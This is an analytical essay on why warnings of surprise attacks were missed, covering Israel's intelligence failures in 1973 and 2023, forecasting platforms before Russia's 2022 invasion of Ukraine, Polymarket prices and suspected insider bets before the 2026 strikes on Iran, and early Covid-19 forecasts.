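The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry led by Israel's chief justice, found that the forecast rested on two assumptions, known as "the conception": Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze its airfields, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israeli officers thought Egypt's leaders knew they would lose and feared a crushing defeat (Shalom, 2024). In December 1972 Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance of Egypt trying to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero", according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*.

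By then Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had stopped waiting for the aircraft. He planned to seize a strip of land across the canal under cover of anti-aircraft missiles and force Israel to negotiate over the rest of Sinai. Sadat did not need to win outright, so Israel's superior forces no longer deterred him. The regime change was his new war aim, which Israeli officers could not detect by counting Egyptian tanks and aircraft.

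They also remembered a recent false alarm. In the spring of 1973 several sources reported that Egypt was about to attack. One of them, Ashraf Marwan, was a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser. He worked for Sadat and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Zeira thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to prepare for it anyway, and the army began an alert that the historical study *We Will be Two Ismails* calls costly. No attack came, which made it harder for Elazar to argue for another mobilization, and Zeira had been right when his colleagues were wrong. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* points out that the Egyptian build-up that autumn also looked much like the one in May.

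The spring alarm may not have been entirely false. *We Will be Two Ismails* reports that the US statesman Henry Kissinger took credit for getting the Soviets to make Sadat postpone an offensive, but concludes that Egypt and Syria had already decided to attack in October. When an attacker postpones, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, and those who dismissed it seem to have been right.

### The last ten days

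Almost every sign of attack had an innocent explanation. Most of the early entries below come from the commission's findings, published in English as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*

| Date in 1973 | What Israel learned | How officials read it |
|---|---|---|
| September 24 | The northern commander said Syria's deployment and missiles left him too little warning time | The defense minister, Moshe Dayan, visited the Golan, sent some tanks and guns, and warned Syria |
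| About October 1 | Egypt was massing troops along the canal | An exercise like earlier ones |
| October 2 | A source had named this as the day of a Syrian attack | Nobody could confirm it |
| October 3 | Syria's army was in position to attack | Syria feared an Israeli strike, having lost about a dozen aircraft in an air battle in September |
| October 4–5 | Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria | No good explanation, but still a "low" probability of war |
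| October 6, before dawn | Marwan said the attack would come that evening | War the same day |

On September 25, King Hussein of Jordan had also met Prime Minister Golda Meir in secret. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, it is still disputed whether he explicitly warned of an attack.

The Soviet departures were the hardest sign to explain, because Moscow had no reason to fly families home for an exercise. A memorandum from those days, published by the U.S. State Department, listed several explanations. One was that the Soviets had found out that Egypt and Syria meant to attack. Another was a crisis between the Soviets and the Arabs, which was plausible because Sadat had expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers the year before.

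The Agranat Commission found that the analysts' confidence began to weaken only on the morning of Friday, October 5. Their summary that day still gave war a "low" or even "lower than low" probability. Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits him with a clear approach to managing risk but judges these measures far from sufficient. Most of the army consisted of reservists, who were still at home.

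Marwan had told his handler the night before that war was about to break out, but the message never reached Meir, according to Israel National News. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, flew to London to meet Marwan. At 3:50 a.m. on Saturday an aide woke Meir with Zamir's report. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99%, with a 1% chance that Sadat would change his mind. The official estimate then went from "low probability" to near certainty in one step.

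Zeira notified the army at about 4:30 a.m. that war would start at 6 p.m. It started at 2 p.m., so Israel had about nine and a half hours of warning, while its defense plans assumed about two days. Meir ordered a full mobilization that morning, but the first reservists reached the fronts in haste and out of order.

### One estimate for the ministers

In 1973 a single department of military intelligence produced Israel's national estimate. Analysts read the reports, their superiors settled disagreements, and Zeira presented the result. The same estimate went to the chief of staff, the defense minister, the prime minister and the cabinet. An analyst who disagreed could try to persuade a superior but had no regular way to send ministers a second opinion.

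By October 5, five of the department's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The generals and ministers did not know this, because the paper they received listed many signs of war but called the probability low in its fortieth paragraph. How the views were combined made a large difference. If five analysts say 80% and one says 5%, the median is 80% and the mean is 68%. The agreed text instead gave ministers only the view of the senior officers who expected no war.

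More junior dissenters had even less influence. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, wrote papers on October 1 and 3 warning that Egypt's exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not forward them to headquarters. According to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, an officer who warned that Syria would attack was reprimanded.

Penney recounts in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that US analysts also judged that there would be no attack. But they relied heavily on the Israeli estimate, so their agreement did little to confirm it. Similarly, the IMF's recession forecasts did little to confirm those of private economists, because their errors were almost identical.

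The Agranat Commission blamed the analysts' rigid loyalty to the conception, but it also criticized Zeira's promise to the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The commission found no grounds for such a guarantee. Because commanders trusted the promise, they had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission also held that Elazar should have asked for a partial mobilization at the start of the week and a large one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

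The Agranat Commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It cleared Dayan of direct responsibility and praised Meir's decision to mobilize. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* criticizes the commission for sparing the politicians and leaving out diplomacy, including Meir's secret contacts with the Nixon administration. Meir still resigned after the report caused what Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* calls a political "earthquake".

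The reforms aimed to give ministers more than one opinion. The Mossad and the foreign ministry built up their own research staffs. Military intelligence set up a small "devil's advocate" unit, whose job is to challenge the prevailing assessment and argue for another explanation.

### The warnings of 2023

*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) found that Israeli leaders had formed a new conception by 2023. They believed that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and would not risk the money Gaza received from Qatar and from jobs in Israel. Ten days before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army and of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, agreed that Hamas did not want escalation.

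Israel had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, which the army code-named "Jericho Wall". Military intelligence found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. The 40-page document described an assault on a Sabbath or Jewish holiday, in which drones would disable cameras and communications before fighters attacked bases and villages. Most senior officers regarded it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build. Southern Command's worst case involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes, according to army findings reported by the German broadcaster DW.

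The warnings that Hanauer and Connell collected, mostly from the Israeli press, came largely from people of low rank.

| When | Who gave the warning | What they reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The Gaza Division's intelligence officer | A mass invasion was the gravest threat to the defense of Israel | Senior officials thought Hamas incapable of it |
| July 2023 | "V", a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications | Elite Hamas units were practicing attacks on villages twice a week | A lieutenant colonel called the scenario "imaginary" |
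| Months before the attack | Border sentries, mostly young female conscripts | People with maps were studying the fence, and fighters were training on a mock tank | Superiors told one sentry they were farmers and threatened another with a court-martial |
| By late September | A Shin Bet source in Gaza | Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur | Managers waited for confirmation and did not pass the report up |
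| September 21–27 | The head of the devil's advocate unit | Hamas would soon start a confrontation | No change in the assessment |

Between the evening of October 5 and two hours before the attack, Hamas fighters gradually switched on 45 Israeli SIM cards, which would give their phones better reception inside Israel. At 3:03 a.m. on October 7, Shin Bet sent an alert that this could point to an offensive. But Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier and nothing had followed, as Michigan Public (2025) reported from the agency's own inquiry. Like the Egyptian build-up of May 1973, the earlier activation was a false alarm that made the later warning easier to dismiss.

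Army investigators identified at least five warning signs from that night, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Officers had a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. They also thought Hamas might be nervous because a leak had suggested that Israel was considering killing the group's leaders. Yaron Finkelman, who headed Southern Command on October 7, had concluded in a 2022 discussion of Jericho Wall that Hamas could achieve surprise only if Israel mistook its preparations for a drill or for fear of an Israeli strike. Ynetnews reports that he made both errors himself early on October 7.

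### Why the reforms did not prevent a repeat

The devil's advocate unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, but its head still wrote to senior officials twice and briefed the chief of military intelligence in person on September 27. Although he could get their attention, he had no authority to order another battalion to the border. Officials may also find it easy to discount someone whose job is to disagree.

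Southern Command had also set up "red teams" to re-examine the belief that Hamas was deterred. The teams reported at the end of September and largely agreed with that belief. Other agencies offered little competing analysis. The Mossad was not responsible for Gaza, and Shin Bet had few sources there and shared the prevailing view.

Israel's belief that Hamas would not invade also determined what it looked for, which reduced its chance of finding evidence of a planned invasion. According to Hanauer and Connell, Unit 8200 had stopped covering Gaza at night and on weekends in 2021. It had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios. Only three people in the Gaza Division still studied Hamas's ground forces, because intelligence officers had shifted their effort to rockets.

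Important facts did not reach senior commanders. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, has said he first heard of Jericho Wall after the war began, although he had earlier run military intelligence and Southern Command. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know that Israel had found the core of the plan four years earlier. They might have asked for more troops if they had known how long Hamas had been developing it.

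In an interview with Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph says that many people in military intelligence warned of war in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. Evidence given to an army review supports his view of 2023, indicating that only two or three junior noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out Jericho Wall. A secret ballot of analysts would probably have alerted ministers to the danger in 1973, but probably would have confirmed the official estimate in 2023. The sentries might have voted differently from the analysts, but nobody regarded them as forecasters.

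The record for 2023 is less complete than the one the Agranat Commission produced in under five months. The army and Shin Bet have investigated themselves. In November 2025, a panel of experts under the retired general Sami Turgeman blamed, among other things, a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall (Lappin, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). The army's chief dismissed several senior officers that month. A second retired general, Roni Numa, has examined how officers handled the plan, but his mandate excludes politicians. In October 2026, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

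### Can better design prevent surprise?

The classic account of such failures is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of Japan's surprise attack in 1941. Wohlstetter used "signals" for clues that point to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had plenty of signals before Pearl Harbor, but they missed the attack because the same offices were receiving a mass of evidence for other possibilities, and no one person had all the relevant information. After an attack, historians know which reports mattered, so the signals look much clearer than they did at the time.

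Weak signals can matter in combination. Suppose officers start with a 1% chance of attack, and each of five signs is twice as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. One sign raises the chance to only 2%. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the chance to 24%. An officer who explains away each sign separately stays near 1%. The combined chance would be lower if the signs also tend to occur together during exercises, as phone activity and rocket movements might. Someone has to see all five signs to make this calculation, and no one did on the night before the Hamas attack. The army's investigators thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert.

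The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that such failures are inevitable. Analysts often find the relevant evidence, and leaders hear correct estimates but reject them. The usual remedies create new problems. Officials can learn to ignore a permanent devil's advocate, and analysts who always assume the worst produce constant alarms. In November 1977, Israel's chief of staff publicly suggested that Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem, which led to a peace treaty, might be cover for another war.

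Betts's point about trade-offs also fits the conflicting lessons of the two Israeli failures. After 1973 Israel wanted several agencies to compete, while the army's investigators of the 2023 failure wanted one authority to see everything. Betts warns that centers that pool information can reduce competition between analysts, according to *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of his later book. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, calls it a paradox that major failures remain inevitable even though accurate signals always exist beforehand.

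On this argument, no warning system can be perfect, but some can fail less often or do less damage when they fail. US agencies did warn of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the US handbook on warning intelligence, advised analysts to report a military build-up separately from their opinion of whether war was likely. Under that rule, ministers in 1973 would have had a plain account of two armies ready to attack, whatever Zeira thought of Sadat's intentions. The partial mobilization that the Agranat Commission wanted would likewise have been a response to the build-up rather than to a judgment of intentions. Mobilizing for every build-up would have been expensive, since Egypt held exercises regularly.

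Smaller precautions make sense at much lower probabilities of attack. On the night of October 6–7, 2023, the Gaza Division had 671 soldiers at the border, and 157 of them died the next day. Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said that one hour's warning would have been enough to put village security squads on alert, close the roads and get his fighters into position. Commanders kept the warning signs from the troops partly because Hamas might notice a change and realize what Israel had detected. The army's investigators concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing their sources.

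## Forecasting platforms and betting markets before the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The Israeli warnings of 1973 and 2023 were secret, and many of the people who could have acted on them never saw them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the US government published its warnings, anyone could see satellite pictures of the troops, and hundreds of volunteers were putting probabilities on what would happen. Before the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026, traders had bet hundreds of millions of dollars on the date. Both groups came to expect a war before it began, but the Ukraine forecasters badly misjudged how the war would go, and the Iran traders misjudged when it would start.

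### How early forecasters expected an invasion of Ukraine

Several public websites collected predictions about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers, who earn points instead of money. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning project in the IARPA tournament, runs an open site and also sells its superforecasters' estimates. INFER was a similar site, funded largely by the US government. On Insight Prediction, a new market, people bet real money.

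Most of the Metaculus figures below come from *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), a history the site published just after the invasion. The others come from blog posts written as events unfolded, beginning with Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of late December 2021. A dash means these sources give no figure for that date.

| Date | Metaculus | Good Judgment and INFER | Insight Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
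| December 12, 2021 | 35% | – | – |
| Late December | 43% | – | – |
| January 18, 2022 | 52% | – | – |
| January 31 | 44% | – | – |
| February 2 | 49% | – | – |
| February 12 | 65% | – | – |
| February 14 | – | About 48–60% | 22% |
| February 19 | 75% | – | – |
| February 22 | 89% | – | – |
| February 23 | – | – | 78% |
| At closing | – | 100% and 89% | – |

The sites' questions differed slightly. Metaculus counted an invasion if Russia, or two other members of the UN Security Council, said one had happened in 2022. On Good Judgment's open site, the user Nick-Nolan (2021) asked whether NATO or a member state would accuse Russian ground forces of invading by May 31. INFER's question, archived as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), required at least 50,000 uniformed troops to enter the country. A small push into the Donbas, the eastern region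 that Russian-backed separatists partly held, could have met Good Judgment's test but not INFER's. The different deadlines probably mattered less, because Russia could not keep so many soldiers camped at the border until autumn.

Metaculus's forecast of an invasion of Ukraine passed 50% on January 18, 37 days before Russia invaded. Metaculus describes the rise as steady, but Astral Codex Ten recorded 44% at the end of January and 49% on February 2. The forecast was above 50% again by February 12 and kept climbing. The lead time was five weeks counting from January 18, or about 12 days counting from February 12.

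Good Judgment and INFER were slower. On February 14, Astral Codex Ten reproduced a chart by the forecaster Clay Graubard that tracked the main platforms, whose forecasts ranged from about 48% to 60%. Both sites were therefore near 50% ten days before the war. Good Judgment's superforecasters responded most to news, while INFER's forecast drifted upward whatever happened. *Predicting a global catastrophe* also describes the superforecasters, from memory, as a bit slower than Metaculus. The closing figures in the table are poor evidence of foresight because they may include forecasts made after the attack began.

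Insight Prediction passed 50% only in the last nine days before the invasion of Ukraine. Its founder, the economist Douglas Campbell, later explained that one trader had bought nearly all the "No" shares, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). The market's total volume was under $400,000, so one wealthy skeptic could hold the price down. Other traders could have made a large profit by betting against this person, but they did not bet enough. Manifold, which uses play money, was at 36% on February 14 and barely reached 50% before the invasion.

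Real-money markets provided little evidence of how well they could forecast the invasion. The newsletter Global Guessing's *Interlude* found only two that covered it, and both had few users. Polymarket, PredictIt and Kalshi, the better-known markets, avoided the question.

The volunteer sites did well here. In mid-February, Metaculus forecasters considered an invasion more likely than not, while many well-known commentators were still dismissing the idea. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, a 60% forecast on February 14 scores 0.16, while Insight Prediction's 22% scores 0.61. One event cannot establish which site is better in general. Weighting forecasters by track record did not help here. About a week before the invasion, Metaculus's weighted forecast was 65%, while the plain median of its forecasters was 79%.

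Some individual forecasters expected the invasion well before the crowd did. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Graubard recalled giving an invasion a 62% chance around January 1, lowering it during talks between Washington and Moscow, and raising it to 88% at the start of February. By the end, Graubard was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster in the same interview, had said in January that an invasion probably would not happen because it did not make sense.

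### The American warning and its doubters

The US government expected an invasion of Ukraine earlier than forecasters on any of the platforms did. William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow in early November 2021 to tell Russian officials that Washington knew what they were planning, and US officials briefed NATO allies the same month. In early December they made public part of the intelligence, which described a plan to attack as soon as early 2022 with 175,000 troops, about 70,000 of whom were already near the border. INFER's question, which opened a week later, cited this intelligence. The Metaculus forecast at that time put the chance of an invasion at about one in three.

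Satellite pictures confirmed the build-up, but they could not show whether President Vladimir Putin meant to use the troops. Officials later told reporters that the United States had relied on intercepted communications and human sources to judge his intentions. It could not publish this intelligence, and it shared only some of the details with allies. Instead, officials released specific predictions, such as a claim on February 3 that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On February 11 they said an invasion could begin at any time and urged Americans to leave Ukraine. Forecasts of an invasion jumped on the forecasting platforms that day. The public still could not see the underlying evidence, so the crowd's later forecasts depended partly on how much it trusted Washington.

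Britain shared the American view, but French and German officials were skeptical. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said after the invasion that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be so damaging to Russia that it would choose another option. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the war began and had to leave by road. Many Europeans also remembered 2003, when the United States had gone to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

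Ukraine's government had another reason to play down the danger. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He later said that open preparation for war would have cost the country billions of dollars a month. Some American officials had named February 16 as a likely date for the attack, and the warnings looked less credible when that day passed without one.

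De Neufville calls his own mistake mirror imaging, the assumption that another person sees a situation as you do. French analysts, who rightly expected the invasion to be ruinously expensive, made a similar mistake in assuming that Putin knew this. Israel reasoned similarly in 1973 when it concluded that Egypt would not start a war it was bound to lose.

### The fall of Kyiv that did not happen

Before the invasion, forecasters had a fairly good idea of which cities were most at risk. On February 14 their forecasts implied that if Russia invaded, it had an 80% chance of taking Mariupol, a 66% chance of taking Kharkiv and about a 30% chance of taking Kyiv or Odesa. Russia took Mariupol but not the other three.

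Once the attack began, forecasters became much more pessimistic. On the first day, the Metaculus forecast that Kyiv would fall by April 1 rose as high as 90%. Part of the increase made sense, because the earlier forecast had allowed for a limited invasion of the east, and Russian columns were now driving toward the capital. Polymarket traders were also pessimistic, putting Zelensky's chance of still being president on April 22 as low as 12%. De Neufville recalled a reported US government estimate that Kyiv would fall within four days, and some others expected it to fall sooner.

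The Metaculus forecast was still 69% on February 28. In *Ukraine Post #1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this was too high, since many people had expected the city to fall almost at once and it was not close to falling. Bayes' rule gives a way to check. A fall from 90% to 69% is the correct response if three quarters of the ways the city could fall by April would have happened in the first four days:

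0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1) = 69%.

If forecasters had thought that nine tenths of those ways would be that quick, they should have lowered their forecast to 47%. The forecast kept falling in March, and Astral Codex Ten recorded 2% on March 21. Manifold, which had done badly on the invasion, was closer on Kyiv, with 54% on February 28, although its question was worded differently.

Most of the pessimism came from experts. De Neufville lacked the knowledge to dispute their consensus and mostly accepted it. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, an opinion article about a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the experts were wrong because nearly all of them specialized in the Russian army and hardly any in Ukraine's. American officers had worked with Ukrainian units for years, but analysts in Washington may not have asked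 them much. The article also argues that the error may have made Western governments slower to send weapons, because there seemed little point in arming a country expected to lose soon.

People who were right about whether Russia would invade Ukraine were often wrong about how the invasion would go, and vice versa. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine and therefore predicted that it would not try. The commentators Anatoly Karlin and Richard Hanania expected the invasion but thought Ukrainian resistance would collapse. Anyone who assumed that Putin understood the military situation would expect either a successful invasion or none. A failed invasion was likely only if Putin was mistaken, and few forecasters gave that possibility enough weight.

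### Polymarket before the strikes on Iran

By 2026 Polymarket no longer avoided questions about wars. Its question "US strikes Iran by...?" had 63 deadlines between January 11 and December 31, each with its own contract. A contract paid $1 if a strike happened on or before its deadline, so a contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) call such a set of contracts a deadline ladder in *Whether Is Not When*.

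The prices below come from Fan and colleagues, Israel Hayom's *What are Polymarket bettors wagering on Iran strike?* and bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). Those in the last row come from Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Strike that day | By February 28 | By March 31 | By a later deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
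| January 30 | – | About 60% | – | – |
| February 9 | 3% | 23% | 41% | 53% (June 30) |
| February 21 | – | 20% | 63% | 75% (December 31) |
| February 23 | 2% | – | – | – |
| February 27 | – | 7% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| February 28, 71 minutes before the news | – | 17% | – | – |

Traders correctly judged a U.S. strike on Iran likely but misjudged its timing. A week before the attack, they gave a strike a 63% chance by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year. But the contract that expired on the day of the attack fell from about 60% to 7% over the four weeks before it. Traders had also been wrong in January, when the contract for a strike by January 31 reached 78% on January 14 and no strike came.

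The low price for February 28 was understandable. The United States and Iran had scheduled talks in Geneva for February 26, and on February 21 the White House had given Iran 15 days to reach an agreement. Traders who believed the ultimatum would have expected no attack before March 8.

Iran was a fairly typical case. Fan and colleagues collected 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that took place and dated each by its first public report. Of the 193 that had a contract trading the day before, 56% were priced at 50% or more, as were all 51 central bank decisions in a comparison group. The median price a day ahead was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32% for military strikes. Heavier trading did not lead to earlier warnings.

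These results make Polymarket's own accuracy figure look less impressive. The company reported in 2025 that its prices were on the correct side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they closed. About three quarters of its yes-or-no markets end in "No", so a price that always stayed below 50% would have been right most of the time.

### Knowing that a war is likely and knowing its date

Suppose forecasters believe there is a 50% chance of war within four months, or 120 days, and have no idea which day is most dangerous. If *d* is the chance on each day that peace has lasted until then, the chance of getting through all 120 days is

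(1 − *d*)¹²⁰ = 0.5,

which makes *d* about 0.58%. The chance of war in the next week is about 4%. Greater confidence that war is coming hardly changes this. If the forecasters were certain of a war but thought every day equally likely, the chance for any given day would still be only one in 120, or 0.8%. To give a high probability for tomorrow, they need information about the date itself.

The same calculation for Iran shows that traders had some idea of the timing. On February 21, they put the chance of a strike by December 31 at 75%. Spread evenly, that would have implied about 3% for the following week, but the actual price was 20%. Traders were right to see the coming week as unusually dangerous, since two aircraft carriers were in the region or heading there, but they were far from expecting the strike on a particular day.

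Fan and colleagues applied this test to 282 ladders. They scored the prices separately on whether and when each event would happen, against a baseline that spread the risk evenly. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and the margin of error on that part included zero. Almost all of the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. For 50 events, the researchers looked for the first deadline priced at 50% or more one day before each event. Eight events had no such deadline, and for the other 42 it fell a median of 18 days after the event.

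Governments choose the date of an attack, keep it secret and sometimes change it. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, President Trump said the forces had been ready to go on several earlier days, so an observer who had learned the original date would have predicted the wrong day.

### Bets placed hours before the attack

A few traders may have known the date of the Iran strike in advance. Mitts and Ofir describe six newly created accounts that together made about $1.2 million, mostly on the February 28 contract, at prices as low as 10 cents. One of them, "Magamyman", first bet 71 minutes before the news broke and made about $553,000. Quartz credits the $1.2 million figure to Bubblemaps, a firm that analyzes public blockchain records. Block Scholes' *Did Polymarket traders call the US airstrikes on Iran in advance?* (2026) describes another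 new account that made a profit of $468,000 on about $60,000. It spread its bets over several deadlines, which would fit someone who knew roughly when the strike would happen but not the exact day.

The pattern had appeared earlier in bets on the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites of June 21, 2025. Eight accounts made $1.8 million on those strikes, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). People had placed 19 large bets at long odds, worth $164,292, on the three contracts that the strikes settled as "Yes", but only one on the two contracts that expired just before the strikes. Across Polymarket, large bets at 35 cents or less won 14% of the time, compared with 52% in military markets.

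Prosecutors have brought charges over bets on other operations. In February 2026, Israeli authorities indicted two people for using classified information to bet on the June 2025 war with Iran, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. In April, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using secret plans for the Maduro operation to make $409,881 in 13 trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

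The evidence that traders had inside information about the February 2026 strike is circumstantial. The blockchain shows when an account bet and how much it won, but not who owns it or what that person knew. Mitts and Ofir accept that some of the trades could be coincidences or hedges against other positions. Investigators also started with winning accounts, so they may have missed other new accounts that bet on a strike by January 31 and lost. Block Scholes found that among the 42 most profitable traders it studied, the median account was 39 days old before it first bet on a strike and had traded in 98 markets, which looks more like habitual betting than trading on leaked information.

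Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairings of an account with a market as suspicious and found that these bets won 69.9% of the time. Profitability was one of the five signals they used to flag the pairings, which partly accounts for the high win rate. The 52% figure for military markets should also be read with caution, because one strike can settle a dozen contracts at once, and many of the winning bets therefore come from a handful of events. Neither problem explains why the bets of June 2025 avoided the wrong days.

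### Whether informed bets give usable warning

Even if all the suspicious accounts belonged to insiders, their bets gave the public very little warning. Magamyman started betting 71 minutes before the first news, and so less than 71 minutes before the first bombs. The contract's price was then 17%. It had been higher on January 30, February 9 and February 21, when no attack was hours away, so an observer watching only the price would have seen nothing unusual.

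Watching for sudden price jumps might work better. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that prices on three contracts rose sharply together in the hours before the June 2025 strike. It did not count how often such jumps occur when no strike follows, and without that false alarm rate nobody can say how useful the signal is.

Fan and colleagues ran a more general test of whether recent purchases by new accounts, large accounts and accounts with a record of good timing help predict if an event will happen within three days. Adding these purchases to predictions based on prices alone did not improve them. This result would be expected if insiders behave sensibly, since a trader with secret knowledge has good reason to wait until the operation is certain and to buy cheaply without moving the price.

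Ordinary prices can still support a warning system, though a noisy one. Fan and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether an event would happen within seven days, using 12,573 daily readings, 494 of them from the week before an event. The first method uses only the contract with the nearest suitable deadline. The second uses the full ladder of contracts with different deadlines to estimate the chance of an event in exactly those seven days. The false alarm rates below are calculated from their figures.

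| Method | Hit rate | Share of alarms that were right | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract, alarm at 50% | 43.5% | 24.1% | 5.6% |
| Whole ladder, alarm at 50% | 18.8% | 44.5% | 1.0% |
| Single contract, alarm level set to catch half the events | 50% | 21.1% | 7.6% |
| Whole ladder, alarm level set to catch half the events | 50% | 26.5% | 5.7% |

The whole ladder is the better guide, but catching half the events means that about three in four alarms will be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for an airline deciding whether to reroute flights for a few days, but it would be hard to justify evacuating a city on that basis.

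The more officials rely on these prices, the more reason others have to distort them. One trader held down Insight Prediction's forecast in 2022, apparently out of sincere belief. A government planning an attack could do the same deliberately for a tiny fraction of what the operation would cost, although moving a market as large as Polymarket's would take more money. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reports that people bet $425.4 million on geopolitical questions on Polymarket in the week of the strike. Prosecuting insiders would protect military secrets and ordinary traders, but it would also remove from the market the people most likely to know the date of an attack.

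## Experts, markets and disease surveillance in early 2020

Unlike the strikes on Iran, the Covid-19 pandemic had no secret start date, and from late January 2020 anyone could read the World Health Organization's (WHO) daily case counts. China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on January 23. Four weeks later, American share prices had just set a record, and superforecasters gave a 3% chance to a case count that the world reached within a month.

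### What the pools expected

The superforecasters' February estimate below comes from Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), and their March figures come from Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The table also includes a weekly survey of researchers who model infectious diseases, which McAndrew and Reich ran 13 times between February and May (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week, and the pooled forecast was the plain average of their probability distributions.

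| Date | The outbreak | Pooled judgment |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | Wuhan officials report 27 cases of pneumonia | – |
| January 30, 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency | – |
| February 18–20 | About 76,000 cases worldwide, 15 of them in the US | Just over 60% of modelers expect more than 100 US cases by April 1. Superforecasters give 3% to more than 200,000 cases worldwide by March 20. US shares peak |
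| Early March | Large outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea | Superforecasters give up to 96% to a total between 100,000 and 200,000 |
| March 11–13 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic. About 125,000 cases | Superforecasters give 86% to the same range and 13% to more. US shares are about 20% below their peak |
| March 16–17 | Fewer than 100 US deaths | Modelers give about 45% to more than 250,000 US deaths in 2020 |
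| March 19 | WHO's count passes 200,000 | – |

The limits that question writers chose suggest that they had a small outbreak in mind. According to McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*, one question in the first survey was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases by April 1. Many of the experts thought it would not, Reich recalled in This Song Is So Sick's *Here's How More Than 20 Infectious-Disease Experts See Coronavirus Playing Out*. The country had 163,199 on March 31, according to *Pandemic March*. On February 21, the highest answer available in Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) was "more than 5,500" deaths by June 1. Deaths worldwide passed 5,500 on March 15.

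Volunteer forecasters on Metaculus sometimes expected a larger outbreak than the question writers had allowed for. Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will be* (2020) covered infections before 2021 on a scale that ended at 100,000. By February 10, forecasters gave a 79% chance that the total would exceed 100,000.

The superforecasters were less careless than their 3% forecast suggests. On February 20, all but about 1,000 of the known cases were in China, where new infections were falling. For the world total to pass 200,000, cases outside China had to grow more than a hundredfold in a month, and they did, doubling about every four days.

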